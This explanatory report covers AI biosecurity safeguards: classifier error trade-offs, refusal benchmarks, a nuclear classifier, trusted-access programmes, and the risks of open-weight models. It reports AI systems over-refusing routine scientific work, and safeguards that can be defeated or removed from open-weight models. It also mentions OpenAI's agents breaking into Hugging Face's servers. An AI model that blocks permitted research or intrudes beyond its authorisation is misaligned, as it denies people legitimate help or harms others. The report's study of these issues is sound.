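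Anthropic's protein-design experiment suggested that scientists might lose little when an older model answers instead, but other comparisons suggest a larger gap between the models. In blinded tests, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the later Mythos 5.1 reached a success rate of nearly 50% in protein design, compared with 23% for Opus 4.8, though on a different set of targets. If the best models improve faster than the fallback models, scientists will lose more each year from the same block.

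### Why most blocked people are innocent

Even an excellent classifier flags mostly harmless requests, because so few requests are harmful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people send a model 1,000,000 biology requests, 10 of them harmful, and that a classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. On average, it would catch 9.5 harmful requests and flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one flagged request in 1,050 would be harmful.

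If the safeguard cut false alarms by 85% without missing any more harmful requests, about 1,500 false alarms would remain. That would be a large improvement for users, but the safeguard would still flag nearly 160 innocent requests for each harmful one it caught.

The table shows what might happen if the developer moved this classifier's cut-off.

| Cut-off | Harmful requests caught, out of 10 | Harmless requests flagged | Extra false alarms for each extra harmful request caught |
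|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, flags 0.1% | 8 | 1,000 | 125 |
| Catches 95%, flags 1% | 9.5 | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| Catches 99%, flags 5% | 9.9 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Blocks everything | 10 | 1,000,000 | 9,500,000 |

Catching the first eight harmful requests causes fairly few false alarms, but catching each further one causes many more. At launch, Fable 5 was close to the bottom row. If nearly all biology requests triggered a fallback in June, and fallbacks then fell by 85% on similar traffic, about 15% of biology requests still triggered one in August, or about 150,000 per million.

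Whether so many false alarms are worthwhile depends on how much harm each one does and what the harmful requests would have led to. If each false alarm wastes five minutes because a slightly weaker model answers instead, the classifier that catches 95% of harmful requests and flags 1% of harmless ones makes users lose about 88 hours for every harmful request caught. If only one harmful request in 10,000 would have led to an attack, users would lose about 880,000 hours for each attack prevented, or 11 working lifetimes of 40 years each. Most people would accept that loss to prevent an attack that kills a thousand people.

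If each false alarm instead took up a researcher's whole working day, preventing one attack would use up about 1,050 working lifetimes. That is harder to defend, and it would not be worthwhile if the attack were likely to kill only a few people. A developer can therefore justify a broad filter more easily if blocked users still get a decent answer, and a reliable fallback may help scientists as much as a more accurate classifier.

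A second check can also help. Suppose the classifier passes everything it flags to a more careful one, which clears 95% of the harmless requests and still flags 95% of the harmful ones. False alarms fall from 10,000 to about 500, while harmful requests caught fall only from 9.5 to about 9. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. If both react to the same words, the second will repeat most of the first one's errors.

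### Tests that count both kinds of error

A model that refused every question would get a perfect score on a test containing only dangerous requests, so a useful test of safeguards also has to measure how much legitimate work they block.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems, each combining a model with software that lets it open files and run analyses. Fourteen specialists wrote 107 tasks. Of these, 61 were routine tasks drawn from published research, and 46 were fictional "red-team" tasks that looked ordinary but hid a hazard in the attached data. The routine and red-team tasks were not matched in pairs. Each system attempted every task three times.

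The systems refused between 7% and 74% of routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of tasks with hidden hazards. Nearly all of them refused routine tasks more often, so refusing at random would have separated the two sets better on this test. Systems that refused more of one set also tended to refuse more of the other (correlation 0.91). The developers had set very different cut-offs for refusal, but no system was much better than the rest at telling the tasks apart.

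Wintermute and colleagues think the systems were mostly reacting to particular words. The routine tasks often contained terms such as "pathogen", while the hazardous tasks avoided obvious ones. A filter that acts before the model has opened the files can check little besides the wording of the request. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of routine tasks, and the model refused only another 4%.

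The design makes filters look worse than they would in everyday use, because the specialists wrote the hazardous tasks to get past a superficial check. The results therefore do not show that filters miss openly dangerous requests. The researchers also say a developer might reasonably refuse some of the routine tasks. Still, testing hidden hazards is fair, because a person with bad intentions is unlikely to announce them.

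The researchers also asked the systems to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of doing it. GPT-5.5 and Grok, the model made by xAI, then refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, up from 13%. Wintermute and colleagues see this as a sign that reasoning about the biology could improve safeguards. But in one set-up, GPT-5.5 itself also refused 20% of the routine tasks, far more than when it was asked to do them. Considering the danger may have made it more likely to refuse any task. Filters also blocked so many tasks before the models could decide that the researchers had few of the models' own decisions to study.

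A newer model, Grok 4.6, reportedly did better. According to xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), it refused 59.2% of the hazardous tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones, and was the only model tested to score above 50% on both. xAI says that Grok often compared a task's stated purpose with the contents of its files before deciding, which a filter on the wording cannot do.

LatchBio, a company that helped create the benchmark, ran this test, so the figures are better evidence than a developer's own tests would be. But xAI has a stake in the result and chose which findings to present. Even in the findings it presented, the model missed about four in ten hazardous tasks and failed to complete more than a third of the routine ones.

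LatchBio combines the two rates into a single, equally weighted score. The score is convenient for ranking models, but developers can't use it to decide where to set a cut-off, because harmless requests are far more common than harmful ones and missing a harmful request can do far more damage than refusing a harmless one. xAI considers refusing useful biology as serious a risk as helping an attacker. Anthropic blocked nearly all of biology at first because it thought misuse could be catastrophic. The two companies could therefore choose different cut-offs even if they agreed on every error rate.

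GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent model, made the opposite kind of error on BioTIER, SecureBio's test of harmless, dual-use and high-risk prompts. It answered 99% of the safe prompts but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best models refused more than 90%. SecureBio does not report in its summary how many safe prompts those models blocked, so it is unclear whether they were better at telling the prompts apart or just stricter. In the example with a million requests, a safeguard with GPT-5.6 Sol's rates would raise the same 10,000 false alarms but catch 6.6 harmful requests instead of 9.5.

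The two benchmarks are consistent, because a system can answer plainly safe questions almost perfectly and still do badly on realistic research. Anyone comparing safeguards should ask for results on dual-use requests, which BioTIER's two headline figures leave out.

### Are nuclear questions easier to sort?

A person studying reactors, cancer treatment or arms control seldom needs to know how to build a weapon, but a vaccine researcher may need to grow a dangerous virus. The boundary between harmless and harmful questions should therefore be clearer for nuclear weapons than for biological ones.

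In 2025 Anthropic announced a nuclear classifier built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that looks after the US nuclear stockpile. NNSA staff first spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency prepared the list at a classification level that allowed sharing, and Anthropic used it to build the classifier.

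The agency could not reveal all its secrets, and Anthropic could not hand over its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on artificial prompts. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300. Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its decisions were correct.

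These figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful. Hardly any real conversations are, so the overall accuracy is a poor guide to performance in everyday use. The absence of false positives is also limited evidence, because if there were about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless prompts would have about a 9% chance of making no mistakes on those 80, but it would produce about 30,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations.

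When Anthropic used the classifier on real conversations, it produced false alarms, flagging some discussions of nuclear weapons prompted by events in the Middle East. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, had more context and correctly identified these as talk about the news. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic staff who were testing the company's defences and did not know it was running. However, those prompts were deliberately worrying, so they resembled the artificial test more than a real attempt to hide something.

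Nuclear questions are probably easier to sort, but the public evidence for this is modest. Mistakes should also do less harm. Anthropic described the classifier as an experimental monitor on part of its traffic, and if a monitor wrongly flags a student's conversation for later review, the student can still get an answer from Claude. A missed request also matters less, because the main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is getting the material. The NNSA's method would be harder to copy in biology, where many of the same laboratory steps would belong on both the harmful and the harmless lists.

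### Looking beyond a single request

People can defeat safeguards, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent this completely. A classifier that catches 95% of harmful requests in a test may therefore stop a much smaller share of determined attackers, and a developer that relies on it alone will underestimate the risk. Wintermute and colleagues describe refusal as one of several layers of defence, along with checks on DNA orders and oversight by research institutions.

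Developers can also look at many requests together. Wintermute and colleagues expect that any harmful project would take many exchanges with a model, and a series of requests reveals more than a single request. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of harmful requests and flags 1% of harmless ones. It would flag an attacker who sent 20 harmful requests about 19 times. If its mistakes were random, an innocent person who sent 20 requests would have less than a one in 500,000 chance of being flagged five or more times. Anthropic keeps all conversations with its most advanced models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests and to identify false positives.

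A classifier's mistakes tend to fall on the same people. A virologist may trigger it every day because all her work resembles what it looks for, while someone who asks mostly about homework may never trigger it. Counting her flags would make her look more like an attacker, and reviewing the same questions again might lead to the same wrong conclusion. Evidence about who she is and where she works would better distinguish her from an attacker.

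## Should vetted researchers face fewer restrictions?

Trusted access gives vetted people or organisations a model with fewer restrictions. For example, the developer checks a virologist's employer, laboratory and reasons for asking before she starts work, so the model can answer her more freely.

Before such programmes existed, companies usually limited risky abilities for everyone. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, which makes DNA to order, called those limits frustrating but right, according to Vesti.bg's *Твърде опасен за хората?*, a Bulgarian account of a TIME article. An OpenAI spokesperson told TIME that trusted access lets the company offer more capable systems to verified users sooner. If so, trusted access reduces the harm from delays as well as from refusals.

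### From application to removal

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes how organisations apply for access to GPT-Rosalind, the company's restricted model for the life sciences. OpenAI does not approve individuals. It checks that each applicant has a legitimate mission, a credible use for the model, proper oversight of its research and the means to control who logs in. It also verifies that private applicants are real businesses and screens them for compliance problems. Government bodies have a separate route, for approved work such as biosecurity and preparing for epidemics.

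Once OpenAI has vetted and approved an organisation, the organisation has to vet its own staff. It must limit the model to staff with a legitimate need, give them no more access than their work requires, guard against misuse by insiders, and withdraw access from people who no longer need it.

The staff get a model that OpenAI trained not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, although it still refuses requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. For GPT-Rosalind-5.5, OpenAI also chose not to use automated monitors that block suspicious answers in real time, so false alarms do not interrupt experiments.

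OpenAI looks for misuse afterwards, using safety classifiers, patterns of account activity, information from the customer and, in some cases, specialist review. Reviewers consider whether the activity fits the purpose OpenAI approved. If a company that applied to work on arthritis drugs began asking how viruses spread, reviewers would have reason to look more closely. OpenAI can ask the customer for an explanation, restrict its access to the model or end that access.

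Monitoring may detect misuse only after the model has given a harmful answer. It offers little protection if an attacker needs only one answer, but it can interrupt a project that takes months, as most weapons projects probably would.

### GPT-Rosalind, from April to October 2026

OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind on 16 April 2026 for business customers in the United States. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research* reports that the first version beat the general-purpose GPT-5.4 in all five scientific categories of the company's own tests, with the biggest gains in chemistry and experimental design. The gap was much smaller on BixBench, a public test of biological data analysis, where GPT-Rosalind scored 75.1% and GPT-5.4 73.2%.

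GPT-Rosalind-5.5 followed in June. OpenAI made it by training GPT-5.5 further on life sciences data, and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* (2026) reports that the new model scored 27.5% in medicinal chemistry, against 25.1% for GPT-5.5, and 21.6% in genomics, against 20.4%. The gain on questions about laboratory experiments was larger, from 55.8% to 63.2%. These are OpenAI's own tests, and Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI research and product leads detail GPT-Rosalind capabilities and benchmarks*, points out that the company's ranking on another of them left out Anthropic's models. Fewer refusals may have mattered more to many customers than the extra training.

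The next version, GPT-Rosalind-6, dropped the extra training. OpenAI published the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) with the model on 30 October, and the Spanish-language news site Infobae (2026) summarises it. GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) as OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, but the two differ in what they will answer and who may use them.

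OpenAI tested both models' knowledge relevant to biological weapons, using questions written with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific. GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions and Astra refused 29.2%. But GPT-Rosalind-5.5 had refused only 1.8%, so a scientist who moves to the new version may get more refusals, at least on the most sensitive subjects. The older model may have refused less often because OpenAI had specifically trained it not to refuse advanced biology questions. A refusal on this test is not necessarily a mistake, because the questions cover the stages of making a biological threat.

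GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3% and Astra 63.3% when refusals counted as wrong answers. Dividing each score by the share of questions the model answered gives about 86% and 89%. This calculation is rough, because OpenAI took the most common of 32 answers to each question, but it fits the claim that the models have the same knowledge and differ in how often they refuse to answer. To avoid underestimating the model's knowledge, OpenAI also calculated a score that counts refusals as correct. GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 85.0% on this measure, above the 80% that indicates High capability. OpenAI classifies it as High for biological and chemical risk, like its predecessor.

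The scientific scores rose a good deal, but the size of the gain depends on which baseline one uses.

| OpenAI test | GPT-Rosalind-5.5, reported in June | GPT-Rosalind-5.5, reported in October | GPT-Rosalind-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicinal chemistry | 27.5% | 28.9% | 49.6% |
| Genomic data analysis | 21.6% | 16.7% | 37.7% |
| Tasks from working scientists | – | 44.0% | 61.3% |

In genomics, GPT-Rosalind-6 scored about 75% higher than its predecessor's June figure and more than twice as high as the October one. Infobae notes that the October genomics test used a different set-up from the one customers get, and that OpenAI ran the tests with the largest reasoning budget it had tried. Such test conditions can change results. On the same day, OpenAI lowered one of Astra's biology scores from 61.6% to 59.2% because Astra could search the web in that test and the comparison models could not.

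Because GPT-Rosalind-6 shares the flagship's weights, scientists get the abilities of the best general model without waiting for a specialised one. The drawback is that a company using it to design cancer drugs also gets Astra's virology abilities. Results from GPT-Rosalind-5.5 suggest that a developer can improve a model's chemistry without also improving its virology. OpenAI did not specifically train that model on virology, and it did slightly worse than GPT-5.5 on a virology test while matching or beating it on OpenAI's other biological and chemical risk tests.

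OpenAI could restore some of the separation by adjusting what the model refuses to suit each customer's purpose. It has already trained Astra so that the model can refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. A similar setting could let an arthritis laboratory use the model for protein design without restrictions while keeping the ordinary limits on virology.

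### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic also offers one model under two sets of restrictions, as Claude Fable and the less restricted Claude Mythos. On 27 August 2026 it announced that it was setting up a programme with the US government to let life scientists use Mythos, and that it had enrolled the first participants.

Anthropic named the programme the Life Sciences Verification Program when it launched Mythos 5.1 a few days later. Participants get safeguards designed for professional research and development, while the restrictions on other subjects stay in place. Mythos 5.1 was then available only to a set of US organisations, and Anthropic said it was coordinating with the government to admit more, including some abroad.

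By mid-November researchers could apply through the programme for access to the newer Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* does not give the number of participants or say whether organisations outside the United States are eligible. The government's role is also unclear. Anthropic calls it a partner but does not say whether officials check applicants. In practice, officials have had considerable power over access. After export controls made Mythos 5 unavailable earlier in the year, Anthropic restored it to a set of US organisations only with the government's approval.

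The published scores make it hard to tell how much participants gain from the programme. Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% in Anthropic's protein-design test, and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. But a scientist outside the programme has to use Opus with its safeguards on, so she may do much worse than 82.6%.

### People who hid what they were doing

The users Anthropic reported blocking in September 2026 had concealed their locations and the purpose of their work, according to *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, a Tom's Guide article that draws on a New York Times report. One had connected from a region where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Other requests came through a platform used by many life scientists, including virologists with links to military institutions.

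One scientist wanted help with a grant proposal for research on modified chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes carry. Such research can have legitimate purposes, and Anthropic could not establish whether this scientist or any of the others meant harm. It closed the accounts because the work was sensitive and the users had hidden it. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reports that the disclosure met some scepticism.

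Anthropic was probably right to close the accounts, since it could not rely on anything these users told it. But concealment is weaker evidence of bad intent than it looks. A scientist in a country Anthropic does not serve has to hide her location to use Claude, and a scientist whose honest questions keep triggering a classifier has a reason to disguise them.

A good trusted access programme would make concealment stronger evidence of bad intent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 1,000 honest virologists and one attacker who hides the purpose of his work. If one in ten of the honest virologists also hides hers to avoid refusals, the attacker is one of 101 people hiding something. If an official route to the same help cuts that to one in 200, he is one of six. This effect would occur wherever honest researchers can join the programme, but it would not help distinguish attackers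 from honest users in regions where Anthropic offers no access.

### Insiders and the example of pathogen licences

The most serious objection to vetting is that an attacker may have excellent credentials. The US Department of Justice concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters of 2001. He died before any trial, and a National Research Council review found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. If the department was right, the attacker would have passed almost any check on his employer and qualifications.

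Vetting can still exclude most people who might misuse a model, but the danger from insiders grows with the number of users. Suppose, to invent a figure, that one vetted scientist in a million would try to use the model for an attack. The chance of having at least one such person is about 5% with 50,000 users and about 39% with 500,000. If monitoring stopped four in five of them in time, the chance that at least one of the 500,000 would get through would be about 10%. A developer that admits more laboratories therefore needs better monitoring.

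Governments have dealt with a similar problem in laboratories that keep dangerous pathogens. In the United States, a laboratory must register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the Department of Agriculture to hold a listed agent. The FBI checks each person who will have access, and the law lists the grounds for exclusion, including serious criminal convictions. Inspectors visit the laboratory, which must report any theft, loss or release. For the most dangerous agents, it must also keep assessing whether its staff are suitable.

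These rules are stricter than OpenAI's in an important way, because a public authority checks every individual instead of leaving that to the employer. They are fairer to applicants, who can read the criteria and appeal against a refusal. OpenAI's card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 does not mention a right to appeal.

An AI company can monitor researchers more closely than a laboratory inspector can, because it can keep a record of every question, while an inspector visits only now and then and sees little of what happens on an ordinary day. But a model's answers are harder to contain than a vial in a freezer, because anyone can copy them and send them to a friend. A company that withdraws access cannot take back the answers the model has already given.

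AI companies could accept a pathogen licence as part of an application, which would save virologists from repeating many of the same checks. This would not help most drug designers, who never handle the listed agents and so have no licence.

### Who decides, and who is left out?

AI companies currently decide who counts as a legitimate scientist. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, thinks governments should make such decisions, even if people disagree about how well governments do it. He compares this to drinking water, where companies aren't allowed to decide how much pollution is acceptable.

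The companies may also compete with their applicants. Business Standard reports that Anthropic has built a biology laboratory and intends to do early drug research in areas that traditional companies find unprofitable. A spokesperson said the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery. Even so, a biotechnology company that applies for Mythos may be asking a future competitor for access, and a rejection without reasons would look self-interested even if safety was the only motive.

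Letting a government decide would remove that conflict, but the programme might not be more open. Anthropic set up its programme with the US government and began with US organisations. It would be better for the government to set and publish the criteria, companies to apply them, and someone independent of both to hear appeals.

Informal criteria would hurt small and foreign laboratories most. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says that it is harder to define a "legitimate" researcher outside US institutions, according to Jaano Junction's *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal*. A reviewer in San Francisco will recognise a large American university, but may know nothing about an equally careful institute in Lagos. Excluding such people adds little safety, as the Nigerian vaccine researcher showed by turning to DeepSeek after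 ChatGPT and Claude limited their answers.

Access programs for vetted researchers can have narrow eligibility. An older OpenAI program, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, is for select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. These institutions request an application from their account representative, so a laboratory without a contract has no representative to ask.

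GPT-Rosalind has become easier to get. OpenAI now offers an OpenAI-managed workspace to qualified organisations that don't have a large corporate account. On 15 October it announced sponsored access for eligible academic laboratories in *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*. But Infobae describes this as a plan for US universities, and the release of GPT-Rosalind-6 did not widen eligibility. A retired professor or an independent inventor still needs an organisation to apply.

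Anthropic already checks scientists outside the United States before giving them less sensitive access. In August it offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists around the world, on condition that the head of an academic or non-profit laboratory first verified his or her position. Confirming somebody's job does not show whether the laboratory is safe, so it would not be enough for Mythos. It could be a first step, followed by a biosafety check by a national regulator or a partner university. Unaffiliated researchers could apply through an institution that agreed to supervise them.

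### Confidential work

Monitoring requires keeping records of researchers' questions, and those records could reveal a drug company's unpublished molecules, which may be its most valuable property. The company has even more reason to worry about who can read its questions if the AI developer also does drug research.

Anthropic is introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards as an alternative to keeping conversations itself for 30 days. The records stay on computers that the customer controls, and automated checks run there. Until the system is ready, some cybersecurity customers who already had zero-data-retention agreements with Anthropic can continue under them. The Mythos 5.2 page lists no such exception for life scientists.

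Under the new system, the customer does any human review itself by default. This is a reasonable way to catch a rogue employee, because a company such as a drug maker also wants to prevent misuse by its staff. It would work much less well if the whole organisation was dishonest, since the people planning the misuse would be reviewing their own conversations. The initial check on the organisation therefore matters more when its data stays private. For sensitive subjects such as virology, Anthropic could require an outside reviewer, bound by confidentiality, to see whatever the automated checks flag.

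### What would show that vetting works?

A trusted access programme has to admit honest scientists quickly, then help them, and keep out or catch the rest. OpenAI's card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and Anthropic's page for Mythos 5.2 contain no approval rates, waiting times or counts of detected misuse, so outsiders have little basis for judging how well either programme does this.

An approval rate would be informative mainly if the AI company broke it down by country and type of institution. If 80% of large US companies but only 10% of African universities were approved, the AI company would need to explain the difference. An overall rate of 90% could mean either that applicants were careful or that the checks were lax. To find out which, the AI company could hire testers to submit false applications and count how many were approved.

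Approval delays matter because models quickly become outdated. GPT-Rosalind-6 came out at the end of October, and by late November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it also rates High for biological and chemical risk, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A laboratory that waited three months for approval might receive a model that OpenAI had already replaced.

A programme with more qualified applicants than places could admit them in random order, then compare the laboratories admitted first with those still waiting. This would show whether the less restricted model sped up research, which a company's own test scores cannot show.

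Counts of detected misuse are the hardest to interpret. Zero cases could mean that nobody misused the model or that the monitoring missed everyone who did. Companies could tell these apart by having approved testers inside customer organisations behave suspiciously at random times. If the monitoring caught all 20 of 20 such tests, it would probably catch at least 86% of similar behaviour, though a real insider might be more careful than a tester. Anthropic's September cases do not resolve this uncertainty for vetted users, because they appear to involve people using ordinary accounts.

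Some of these figures would take a year or more to collect. OpenAI and Anthropic could publish waiting times sooner, without revealing anyone's research, because they presumably have the date of every application and decision.

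## What can be done about models that anyone can download?

Vetting, monitoring and filtering work only while the developer runs the model on its own computers. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy the model and run it without the developer seeing what they ask. A user can remove the model's trained refusals, or run it without the separate safety classifier. If the developer later discovers a danger, it cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

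A licence that forbids misuse is hard to enforce. In *Beyond the Binary*, a report from a Brussels think tank, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write that the Chinese military allegedly used Meta's open-weight models even though the licence prohibited military use. They also warn that users can weaken safeguards by accident. A hospital that trains a model further on its own records may end up with one that refuses fewer harmful requests, and standard tests often miss the change.

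### What openness provides

Because the developer cannot see or control the copies of an open-weight model that people run themselves, a hospital can analyse patients' records without sending them to an AI company, and a drug company can keep its unpublished molecules secret. Users pay for computing but not for each answer, and nobody can withdraw the model from them. Independent researchers can study its internal workings, which companies that sell access to closed models rarely allow. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* adds that startups, teachers and governments get tools that would otherwise be unavailable to them.

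Open models can also help when a closed model's safeguards wrongly block legitimate work. After OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, the safeguards on Claude and other closed models misclassified the investigation as another attack and blocked it. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

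In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Their letter acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that openness helps people find and fix weaknesses. Dario Amodei of Anthropic disagreed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, writing that the opposite seemed "at least as likely" to him. Both sides have money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

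The letter's argument is stronger for hacking than for biology. A software company can sometimes fix a weakness within hours of learning about it and send the repair to every customer. A vaccine takes months to develop, test and manufacture, and then people have to receive it. Giving attackers and defenders the same model at the same time could therefore favour the attackers in biology, even if it favoured the defenders in computing.

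### RAND's tests of open-weight models

In a 2026 study, Steph Guerra and colleagues at RAND tested several open-weight models for biosecurity risks and found their capabilities "quite comparable" to those of the leading closed models. They also found that removing the open models' safeguards took little effort or money.

This result does not mean that anyone with a good computer can make a biological weapon. The beginners in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial gained little from leading closed models that lacked the usual safety classifiers. An open-weight model of similar ability would probably have helped them about as little, though newer models and more experienced users could do better.

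Open-weight models also tend to start with weaker safeguards. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers 52 models from ten developers. The strictest model refused almost all dangerous questions, while the most permissive refused fewer than 10%. No open-weight model came close to the refusal rates of the strictest closed models. Better refusals would still be worth adding because they would stop people who do not know how to modify a model or will not make the effort, though they would do little against a determined group.

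Open models usually trail the best closed ones. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI that the lag was 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, and they think it has since shrunk. Moonshot, a Chinese company, says its open-weight Kimi K3 is still behind the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI, though it beats some closed models at certain tasks. A closed model's safeguards may therefore restrict access to its capabilities for only a year or so, until an open model can do the same things. That delay is useful if governments and companies work on other defences in the meantime.

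### How much harm does one release add?

Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with available models, tools and information. It depends as much on what is already public as on the new model.

The table uses the earlier invented example, in which attacks would cause 1,000 expected deaths a year without AI and a model without safeguards would add 400. Here, a developer is deciding whether to publish the weights of such a model.

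| What is already available | Deaths added by AI before the release | Deaths added by AI after it | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No comparable model | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| A comparable closed model with safeguards | 120 | 400 | 280 |
| A comparable open-weight model | 400 | 400 | 0 |

In the second case, the closed model's safeguards prevent 70% of the added danger until the people they block switch to the new open model. One company's release can therefore undo another company's safeguards. In the third case, withholding the model would deprive honest users of it without protecting anyone.

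Delaying release can help even if a rival is certain to publish a similar model. If the rival will publish in six months, waiting until then averts about 200 deaths in the first case. The developer would have to weigh the averted deaths against six months of lost benefits.

OpenAI made this kind of comparison before it released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in August 2025. It trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to imitate what an attacker might do with the weights. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that this version did worse than the closed model o3, which OpenAI had rated below its High threshold. The version might have been slightly more capable in biology than existing open models. The test was a good one because it covered the model an attacker could make as well as the one OpenAI published. But o3 was already better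 than most experts at written virology questions, so a score below o3's does not prove that a model is harmless.

### Why small risks can add up

A slight increase in risk may be acceptable once, but developers keep releasing models. Suppose expected deaths start at 1,000 a year and each of 20 releases raises them by another 5%. The first release adds 50 expected deaths a year, an effect far too small for any laboratory trial to detect. After the twentieth, expected deaths reach about 2,650 a year.

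Total risk can rise even when every developer correctly calculates that its own release adds none. Suppose two companies publish equally dangerous models on the same day, and together the models add 400 deaths a year. The marginal risk of each release is zero, because withholding one model would have prevented no deaths while the other was available.

Releases can also become dangerous in combination. A biological AI tool may be of little use to someone who can't operate it, and a chatbot may be unable to design a protein by itself. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven AI agents could choose biological tools and begin using them. The paper does not establish that the agents could design anything dangerous, and it recommends testing that next. But a new agent can increase the risk from a tool published years earlier,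 when a reviewer might reasonably have judged it safe.

OpenAI and Anthropic compare each model with what was available on a fixed date. This shows how much danger has built up since then, and so how much to spend on defences that do not depend on the model. Reviewers also need to compare a new model with what is public today, to see whether withholding it would protect anyone.

The most important decision is whether to release the first open-weight model with a dangerous ability, because developers can cite that release to justify every later one. It makes sense to examine a model closely if it would surpass everything already public, and to let developers release weaker models after lighter checks. These checks should still consider what the model could do when someone connects it to other tools.

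### Evo and the designed viruses

University researchers often publish their biological AI tools in full so that others can check and build on the work, while drug companies usually keep their tools and data private. Guerra considers the university tools more concerning because they are public, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

The genome models Evo 1 and Evo 2 show both the promise of models that anyone can download and the difficulty of managing their risks. They learn patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text, and can then write new sequences. Evo 2 learned from about nine trillion DNA letters from all the main branches of life. Researchers used the two models to make 16 working bacteriophages based on ΦX174, a small virus that infects bacteria.

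Evo could benefit medicine beyond bacteriophage treatments. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that Brian Hie, a Stanford researcher who used Evo to design a bacteriophage, says newer versions can also generate proteins that might help fight cancer but could create new toxins.

The experiment is weaker evidence about human diseases. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* found no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen that worked in a laboratory. A new sequence is also not necessarily dangerous, because a virus needs several other traits to cause a pandemic. Still, the bacteriophages show that AI can design a complete, working virus, which was not certain a few years ago.

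Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses known to infect humans out of its training data to reduce the danger. Other researchers later restored a modest part of the missing ability by training the published model further. The omission made misuse harder, because someone had to collect the missing data and know how to use them, but the developers could not stop anyone able to do so.

### A survey of biological tools

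Evo is one of more than a thousand such tools. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, surveyed them to find out which deserve the most attention. They collected 1,131 tools from published literature, expert suggestions and targeted searches (Zakaria, 2026, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*). The tools fell into eight categories, including protein engineering, vaccine design and predicting the properties of pathogens. The researchers narrowed the list to 367 tools that might be among the most advanced, then chose 57 for detailed assessment.

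RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* scored 57 tools on their misuse-relevant capabilities and on their maturity and availability, then combined the scores. It rated 13 tools Red, meaning high concern, and 15 Amber, meaning they need case-by-case review. The other 29 needed no immediate action. Of the tools rated potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source, so anyone could obtain and modify them.

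That percentage is evidently eight of the 13 Red tools, so reclassifying one would change it by several points. Availability also counted towards the score, so an open tool was more likely to be rated Red. The figure therefore can't show that dangerous tools are more open than harmless ones. The survey found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easily people could get it.

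The lack of a correlation is worrying, because developers who considered danger when deciding what to publish would have restricted the riskier tools more. However, outsiders cannot check the ratings because the index does not name the tools it assessed in detail, as Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*. Naming the tools would make the ratings easier to criticise but would also show attackers which ones to look for.

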